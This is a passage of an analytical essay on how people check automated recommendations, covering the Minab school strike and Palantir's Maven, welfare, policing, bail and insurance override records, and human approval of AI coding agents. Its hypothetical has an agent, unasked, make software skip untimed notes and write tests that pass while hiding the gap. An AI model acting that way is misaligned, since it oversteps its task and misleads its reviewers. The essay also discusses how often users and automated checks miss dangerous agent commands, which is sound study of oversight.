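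An analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, MIDB, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries and whose automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after the 2019 flag, but nobody updated the record.

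In September 2026, Bloomberg published a reconstruction based on accounts from officials familiar with the inquiry. The New Indian Express gives the fullest summary. After diplomatic talks collapsed, planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. One team working around the clock for five days would have had about seven minutes for each. Several teams presumably worked in parallel, which allowed more time per target, but that would still have left little time to question a target listed with confidence in the records.

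The planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and helps staff choose and rank targets. It reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The system includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but reports differ on what Claude does there. Military Times describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

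According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal. Any of them could presumably have objected, but confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack.

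Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, another safeguard, had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody from the team had examined the site. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone started vetting for this strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

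In this version, the reviewers resemble the careful ones in the simple model of checking, who fail because the decisive fact is missing from every file. But Cohen, citing CNN's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, which prompted users to verify old intelligence again. If that is right, reviewers did not know the building was a school, but commanders had been told that the record might be unreliable and could have ordered a new check.

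People familiar with the campaign disagree about how much Maven had to do with the strike. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the base was a fixed target on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, so AI was not needed to find it. They thought software would have been more likely than people to catch the error, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that some had expected it to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

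These accounts all agree that the record was wrong before Maven used it. They disagree about whether staff would have checked the record more carefully without Maven. If some officers believed the software was checking the data, while its maker regarded that as the military's job, each side was relying on a check the other was not making. The insurer's reviewer and director are in a similar position when each treats the other's signature as the real review.

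Each source also has an interest in where the blame falls. Officers may prefer to blame a vendor, a vendor has contracts to defend, and people who favour military AI have a reason to blame old databases. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, would not blame the tools. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general with no announced role in the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why that person made it.

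Better evidence probably exists in computer logs, which could show how long each reviewer spent examining the site, whether anyone opened recent images, and whether staff checked Maven's recommendations less often than targets from other sources. Bloomberg reported that after the strike, Palantir developed functions for Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for facts that would disqualify a target. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but not that it would have caught the error in February.

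The inquiry has moved slowly. An outside general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By early July, according to Cohen's sources, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. A US official disputed that this was an omission and said that the independent investigation had replaced that review. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the report had been almost finished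 for months.

### Rank, information and deference compared

In each case, an automated system gave a correct warning and people disregarded it. TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb, the hospital's software flagged the overdose and, if CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform warned that its intelligence was old. Advice to trust machines less would not have helped the Tupolev's crew. In the hospital, it might have made the nurse doubt the scan, but it might also have made the doctor dismiss the alert even faster.

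The warnings differed in how much attention their track records justified. A resolution advisory is rare, urgent and usually right, so ICAO could reasonably order crews to follow it. A hospital cannot order doctors to obey every dosing alert if most of them concern harmless discrepancies, but it can make an alert for a 39-fold overdose look different from one for a slight excess. A warning that a military record is old falls between these two. The target may still be right, so the sensible response is to look at a recent image before deciding.

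Missing information explains some of these cases much better than others. In the overdose case, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all had enough information to see the error. The Tupolev crew had heard the correct advice but did not know that the controller was unaware of it. At Minab, the crucial fact was in a separate system, so every reviewer who relied on the main record lacked it, which is a common-cause failure. One person with a current photograph or a web browser might have been enough to catch the error, whereas another lawyer reading the same record would have added very little.

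The effect of rank is hard to isolate in any of the three cases. The copilot without duties spoke up and the man in command decided otherwise, which fits a steep authority gradient but also an honest disagreement under unclear rules. The nurse described trusting the order rather than fearing the doctor. In terms of the rule for when someone objects, her estimate *p* of the probability that the order was wrong was too low, and there is no sign that *D*, what she stood to lose by contradicting a superior, held her back. At Minab, the people who reportedly set the warnings aside were senior. Encouraging juniors to speak up might have helped if any had doubts, but there is no public evidence that they did.

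The crew deferred to a person over a machine, while the nurse deferred to both people and a machine. She could not have separated the two, because the computer was displaying what a doctor had typed. The same may be true of Maven's users. If a system includes an old human classification in a new recommendation, a reviewer may think the software has examined the site when it has only copied the label.

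### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The evidence behind these accounts is uneven. The BFU had recordings timed to the second, but they captured what people said and did, not what they thought. Wachter interviewed the staff, but people remember their own decisions imperfectly. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulation recalled cues that had never appeared. For Minab, outsiders have second-hand descriptions of an unpublished report.

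Even a perfect reconstruction would have another weakness, since investigators choose a chain to study because it failed. Skyguide let controllers work alone on quiet nights for years, and on nearly all of those nights the aircraft landed safely. We cannot tell from one collision how much the practice raised the risk. Similarly, nobody writes a book about the times a nurse questions a strange dose and the pharmacist corrects it. Wachter could write his book because the hospital, the staff and the family agreed to make the case public. The physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) commended them for this in *How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal dose*.

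Knowing the outcome also makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence and that one of the 300 was a school. The warning seems to identify the school only in hindsight, because 299 other sites carried the same warning. An officer who ignored all 300 warnings would have been wrong only about the school.

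Ignoring the warning would still be unreasonable. The UN mission counted 157 dead, so leaving all 300 warnings unchecked would mean about one death for every two warnings, while checking a site might take an analyst an hour. But the example shows why a fair judgement depends on the number of warnings as well as on the one that mattered.

In *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Johnson (2004) tried to limit hindsight by rebuilding the timeline from the separate viewpoints of the two crews and the controller. The controller's second instruction looks much less reckless in this timeline, because he had heard nothing about an advisory to climb. The method helps to explain a decision, but it doesn't show what other people decided in similar circumstances. Making that comparison for Minab would require finding every target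 with the same warning and counting how many somebody checked again, how many proved to be wrong, and how many of the wrong ones the reviewers removed in time.

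## Override records from welfare, policing, courts and health care

Logs of what an organisation's software recommended and what its staff did allow comparisons that a single accident does not, because they also cover cases in which nothing went wrong. The easiest figure to calculate from them is the override rate. Officials and critics both cite it as a measure of how well people check a machine, but it is a poor measure on its own.

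### What an override rate can reveal

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and staff override 50. The overrides could fix every error, or they could fix none and replace 50 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Three hypothetical offices have the same override rate but very different results.

| Office | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Mistakes at the end |
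|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 950 | 5% | 50% | 2.6% | 50 |
| C | 0 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 5% | 0% | 5.3% | 100 |

The catch rate is again the share of wrong recommendations that staff stop, and the false-override rate is the share of correct ones that they reject. The last column is the sum of the errors that staff missed and the mistakes they introduced.

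Office B's staff can tell good recommendations from bad, since they reject half of the bad ones and fewer than 3 per cent of the good ones. Yet the office ends with 50 mistakes, as many as the software would have made alone. If accepting a bad recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a good one, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. An office that chose its 50 overrides at random would catch two or three errors on average and end with about 95 mistakes.

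If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, then

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

An organisation that knows only its override rate cannot work out *c* or *f*. If it also has a rough idea of how often the software errs (*w*), it can work out a ceiling on the catch rate by dividing the override rate by *w*. If staff override 1 per cent of recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is right. A very low override rate can therefore show that a check is weak, although a high rate can't show that it is strong.

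### Job seekers in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". People in profile 2 could apply for the widest range of help, while those in profile 3, about a third of the total, could get almost none. The software scored 24 answers. It took eight, such as age and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile the software proposed.

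Counsellors almost never changed the automated profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that staff altered 0.58 per cent of them. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, counsellors would have corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors.

The counsellors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled that many, the ministry's figures imply that those who ever changed a profile changed fewer than three on average.

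Lack of time is one explanation. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions. A counsellor who changed a profile also had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded all these changes, and the ministry could inspect them later.

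The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors in those offices had the formal authority to change a profile, but using it meant defying their manager for someone they had met only minutes earlier. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

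These causes are hard to separate, because the same people were short of time and afraid. But AlgorithmWatch also found that offices differed widely. In many areas the computer's result was in effect the final decision, while in others it was only one part of a broader assessment. The software and its warning were the same everywhere, so the differences must have come from local factors such as caseloads, managers or staff habits. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, likewise traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation and professional norms as well as technology.

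The ministry's guidance on when to override was narrow. Its training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This directed counsellors' attention to possible cheating by job seekers and away from possible errors in the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software used unreliable data about the unemployed and misapplied a psychometric model. Its designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. Such a system is unlikely to have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

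The 0.58 per cent figure still understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because it counts only changes made after the software had calculated a profile. Counsellors had already used judgement in choosing the answers. One question, about what made it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, and others ticked "health restrictions". A counsellor who wanted a different profile could presumably get it by choosing different answers, and this would not appear in any log as an override.

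Human influence did not always help the job seeker either. At one office, counsellors made sure that homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score, which cut them off from most assistance. If overrides were counted as a sign of healthy oversight, these decisions would count as successes.

Nobody later in the chain could correct a mistake, because job seekers had no right to appeal against their profile and could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. Some didn't know they had a profile. Offices accepted over 99 per cent of the system's results, although in an official evaluation 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said the system should change. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the scheme could use, and the government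 decided to abolish it by December 2019.

### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer enters answers to a list of questions (35 in one 2022 case), and the software rates the risk from negligible to extreme. At the higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, while at the lower levels she mostly gets follow-up calls.

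Writers usually report that police leave this system's score unchanged 95 per cent of the time. Many credit the figure to an audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation, but Eticas (2024) took it from a study published in 2014. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Ten years after the 2014 study, officials gave about the same figure in a New York Times investigation, republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour barely changed in that decade or the officials were repeating an old figure.

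Spain's government announced an overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The Star, 2025). The new version, VioGén 2, had already come into use in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (*The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, says that the reform removed the "no risk" category and required officers to record more about the context of each case. She hopes that this will give officers more room for judgement. Her figure of 95 per cent for how often officers accept the score describes the old system, so it can't show whether the reform worked.

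The figure also doesn't show that officers' power to override is mainly a power to raise scores. They can raise a score by hand if they see a higher risk, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains. A mistaken override therefore wastes some police time, but a missed error can lead to a death, so police should accept many needless increases to catch one score that is too low. If 10 per cent of women received a score that was too low, a 5 per cent override rate would have corrected at most half of those scores.

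The Times looked for errors in the VioGén assessments of women who were later killed by a current or former partner. There were at least 247 such women, and the Interior Ministry would not disclose their scores. Judicial reports gave scores for 98 of them, of whom 55 (56 per cent) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, or 22 per cent, which is misleading because the total includes women whose scores are unknown.

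That 56 per cent is alarming, but it isn't evidence that the scores were worthless, because about 83 per cent of the women with active cases in 2024 were in the low-risk categories. Scores assigned at random in the same proportions would have put about 81 of the 98 in those categories. The comparison is rough, since the deaths come from earlier years and police protection may have saved some women with high scores. The ministry also says that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

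Individual cases show more clearly what an officer could have noticed. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the Times that police had not interviewed them. Police had also not spoken to staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The officer could have raised the score, but had little reason to without this information.

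The score then affected people who had never met the officer. When Hemid's brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. She appeared in court with a black eye. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. The judge was supposed to be an independent check on the score, but the score was part of the evidence before the court.

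Caseloads matter here, as they did in Poland. Police in the province of Seville receive about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. Her score rose to extreme only after she began working with a specialist lawyer, who had time to draw out the missing information.

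### Child-welfare calls with faulty scores

Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at noticing wrong scores. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records from several public services to estimate the risk to the children. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases.

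Because of the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score a worker had seen with the score the tool should have shown. They found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers' decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply been ignoring it.

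The workers could do this because they had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. The tool drew on administrative records, while the workers had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which is sometimes enough to settle the matter. They could also look up a family's history themselves. A worker had reason to doubt the score if it was low and the caller described something frightening, or if it was high and the file contained nothing serious. The reviewers at Minab who relied on the main target record had no comparable second source.

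The county's default was to investigate calls with the highest scores, and a worker who wanted to screen one out needed a supervisor's approval. Even when they needed that approval, workers departed from mistaken scores more often than from correct ones. This is encouraging, because the extra step resembles the justification that Polish counsellors had to type. The results may differ because a hotline worker could discuss the case with someone who knew the work before the decision took effect, while a Polish counsellor left a written entry that a ministry might later hold against her. Nobody has tested this explanation.

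The study measures errors against the score that the tool would have shown without the fault, but that score could itself be wrong about the child. For example, if the county's records didn't include a violent new partner, the calculation would be accurate but the estimate of danger would be too low. Workers who can notice a faulty calculation might miss an error that comes from the records they consult themselves. The errors in the study were also often mild, and the displayed scores generally still gave a reasonable idea of the risk.

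De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether families of different races and incomes fared differently. At the level they examined, the tool did not significantly reduce or increase existing disparities. They conclude that the county was right to let people disagree with the tool, since every miscalculated score would have taken effect under full automation.

### Targets for insurance reviewers and consent rules for nurses

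A case in American health insurance closely resembles the payment case that opened this account. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care for older patients after they leave hospital. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with past patients and estimates how many days of nursing-home care the patient will need. A case manager follows the patient's progress and compares it with the estimate. If the case manager thinks payment should end, a medical director, who is a doctor, decides whether to issue the denial.

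Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported in 2023 that the company had set a target of keeping the length of stays within 3 per cent of the software's estimates, and later within 1 per cent.

A hypothetical example shows how little freedom that leaves. Suppose the software estimates 17 days for each patient, and a case manager wants three more days, or about 18 per cent more, for one who has fallen. If the target applies to each patient, she misses it by a wide margin. If it applies to her average, she can grant the three days under the 3 per cent target as long as five other patients leave exactly on time. Under the 1 per cent target, 17 others must leave exactly on time.

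A reviewer in that position may believe the estimate is wrong and still follow it. The low override rate would then result from the target rather than from reviewers' agreement with the software. A medical director who trusted her own judgement would still be deferring to the software, as in the invented case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had declared, had a similar problem. The EDPS reports that staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but that performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Many staff processed the notices without a proper review.

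UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps it inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. That could be literally true even if software sets the end date for care and the case manager's job depends on matching it, because a doctor can still make every decision by the proper criteria on paper.

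Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families pursue their claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the case depends partly on whether software made them instead, which the ruling did not settle.

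The families allege that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials, roughly two would turn out to be wrong, and nobody would review the other 998. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But many patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, so a low appeal rate is no evidence that the other denials were sound.

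Some hospitals formally restrict nurses from overriding automated alerts. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a cancer nurse in California who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She was confident the patient's cancer explained the readings, but hospital rules allowed her to override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing as the protocol required, although she thought this exposed him to a needless risk of infection.

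The same article cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17 per cent said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they were not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on the issue, so its survey may have attracted nurses with complaints, and the percentages may not hold for nurses in general.

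A consent rule may still make sense for sepsis, because sepsis can kill within hours and a needless blood test usually does far less harm than a missed infection. But if doctors are hard to reach or resent being called, the nurse will follow alerts she thinks are wrong, and the hospital's log will record each one as accepted.

### Judges who depart from recommendations

American courts offer better evidence about blame, because researchers can compare many judges deciding similar cases. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places, software estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and the court's rules turn that estimate into a recommendation.

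De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research which found that risk assessment tools either had no effect on jailing or fell far short of the sharp reduction that courts and reformers had hoped for, largely because judges differed widely in how often they followed the tools. One of the studies they cite found that judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the racial gap in jailing.

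The economist Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk information behind it. Bail judges in Kentucky received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions about 40 per cent more common. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the official advice if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

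McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame predicts this kind of behaviour. Albright's data do not show the judges' reasons, however, and a judge might also have followed the recommendation because it came from the state and seemed to express official policy. In either case, the recommendation affected decisions in some way other than by changing the judge's estimate of the risk.

Cover from blame can sometimes improve decisions. A wrongful release attracts attention and a needless detention usually does not, so a judge worried about her reputation will jail too many people. A lenient recommendation can offset that worry and bring her decision closer to the one she would make if both mistakes were equally visible.

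*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges' overrides made bail decisions more accurate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

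The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to striking events. That fits the child-welfare result, where workers also had useful information of their own. But the hotline study measured whether people departed from scores that a fault had distorted, while the bail study measured whether departures from a working algorithm led to better outcomes. A judge who is good at spotting calculation errors could still be poor at improving on a sound prediction.

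On these figures, banning overrides would improve the decisions of nine judges in ten and worsen those of the tenth. It would also remove a court's protection against faults like the one in Allegheny County. To let only the best judges override, the court would first have to identify them, which it could not do from override rates.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To identify the best judges, a court has to know what the defendants they jailed would have done if released. Someone in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so the court never learns whether detaining them was necessary. Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random.

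Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 10 reoffend. If the lenient judge's 80 include the same kinds of people as the strict judge's 60, the extra 20 account for the 4 extra reoffenders, so about 20 per cent of the people whom only the strict judge jailed would have reoffended. The estimate depends on both judges ranking defendants in roughly the same order, and it doesn't cover the 20 people whom both jailed. Angelova and colleagues developed a more elaborate method to deal with the same missing outcomes.

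In Spain, the officer's decision changes the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk score, police patrol near her home and nobody attacks her, the record doesn't show whether the patrols prevented an attack or the override was unnecessary. An analyst who counted every raised score without a later attack as a false alarm would penalise the officers whose overrides worked best. Comparing similar women on either side of the boundary between two risk levels could help show what the extra protection achieves, but the government has not released comprehensive data.

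Poland's records have a more basic gap, because nobody established which profile a job seeker should have had. "Employment potential" can't be tested directly, or inferred reliably from how soon someone finds work, because that also depends on the help she receives. Allegheny County had a correct score to compare with only because it found and disclosed the fault. An organisation that doesn't want to wait until a fault is discovered has to plant errors or have independent experts decide a sample of cases again.

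Pressure on reviewers is even harder to trace, because a log shows that a reviewer accepted an estimate but not that she disagreed with it and was afraid to miss a target. The change in naviHealth's target could make that pressure measurable if the litigation makes the company's records public. Researchers could then compare how often case managers departed from the estimate under the 3 per cent and 1 per cent targets, for patients with similar injuries and progress. A sharp fall would suggest that the change in target, rather than any difference in the patients' condition, had affected decisions. Someone would still have to examine the patients' files to learn when a departure that the case manager decided against would have been right.

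## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Hotline workers and bail judges receive a recommendation and then decide what happens. An AI agent carries out a series of actions itself, using software tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Its supervisor is usually asked to approve either one step of work already under way or the finished result. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface. Much of the evidence on approval also concerns computer code.

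### From the agent to the live service

Suppose the vendor in the invented payment case decides its software should read care homes' notes after all. A developer gives the job to an agent. The agent chooses a free public library, a package of ready-made code, to open the notes. It finds a fault in the library, writes a correction, and then writes the vendor's own new code. Some night staff leave the time off their notes, and the agent makes the software skip any note without a time. Nobody told it to do this, and it doesn't ask. The software will therefore miss some of the falls the vendor wanted it to find.

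| Who approves | The request | Already settled by then | What a refusal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, while the agent works | May the agent install this library? | The choice of library and the general approach | Stop that one command |
| Developer, at the end | Is the change ready for review? | How to treat notes without a time, and what to test | Send the agent back to work |
| Senior reviewer at the vendor | May the change join the vendor's code? | The whole design, which the developer has vouched for | Delay the project |
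| Outside maintainer, who looks after the library | May the correction join the public library? | How the vendor uses the library | Keep the correction out, though the vendor can still use its own copy |
| Engineer in charge of the live service | May the new version go live? | All of the code | Keep the old version running, or restore it later |

Programmers call a change submitted for this kind of approval a pull request, and they merge it when they accept it. The senior reviewer sees several hundred lines, one of which is the rule about notes. All the tests pass, because the agent wrote them and gave every test note a time. She could find the line by reading closely, but to recognize the problem she would also have to know that night staff often leave out the time. The outside maintainer sees only the correction to the library, which is sound. Restoring the old version later would remove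 the faulty code, but it wouldn't help a patient whose payments had stopped in the meantime.

An approval can also cover actions the agent has not chosen yet. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. For example, a developer who lets the agent install packages for the rest of the session has approved any package it later chooses to install.

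### Approving, automating and interrupting

The companies that sell AI agents have the best records of how people supervise them, but they are measuring their own products. Anthropic's February figures on approval come from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic published more figures in August, when it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace most of those requests.

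| Measure | Result | Share of what | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Sessions | February |
| Interruptions by the user | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users | Turns | February |
| Approvals | 97% | Permission prompts shown | August |
| Rejected plans | 39% | Plans that the agent presented for approval | August |
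| Permission checks switched off from the start | 25% | Sessions | August |

A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. One session can contain many turns, and one turn can contain many actions, so the percentages in the table can't be added or compared directly.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but they don't necessarily supervise less. Suppose a task takes an agent 40 actions. A new user approves all 40 but reads only the first few requests. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches what it does, and stops it at the 23rd action, when it opens the wrong file. She approved no actions individually, but she may have supervised the agent better. Anthropic similarly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

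That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn gives them more chances to interrupt, and interruptions per hour of the agent's work may not have risen. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and users had stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in only 32 per cent of them. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also presumably found the tool useful, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

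Interrupting an agent also works only if the user can still undo what it has done. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions through its public interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in its sample.

Users who approve 97 per cent of commands could in principle be stopping every dangerous one, if fewer than 3 in 100 are dangerous. The approval rate alone therefore cannot confirm Anthropic's suggestion that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The rate also excludes commands that never produce a prompt. As of June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

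The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39 per cent, shows that users don't approve everything. Users see a plan before the agent has settled the details, and they can judge it against what they wanted. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

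The testers would also have added little to the automated check. It let 116 commands through, and testers stopped 6 of them. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have stopped about 16. Perhaps the commands that got past the automated check were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving the command destroyed nothing, so developers whose own work is at risk may be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since the automated check lets its agents work longer without stopping. It also did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this test.

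Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The rates apply only to flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

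OpenAI has made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent approves or denies certain actions in place of the user. In both products, people may now do most of their checking when they review the finished code.

### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

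Among 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, the main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

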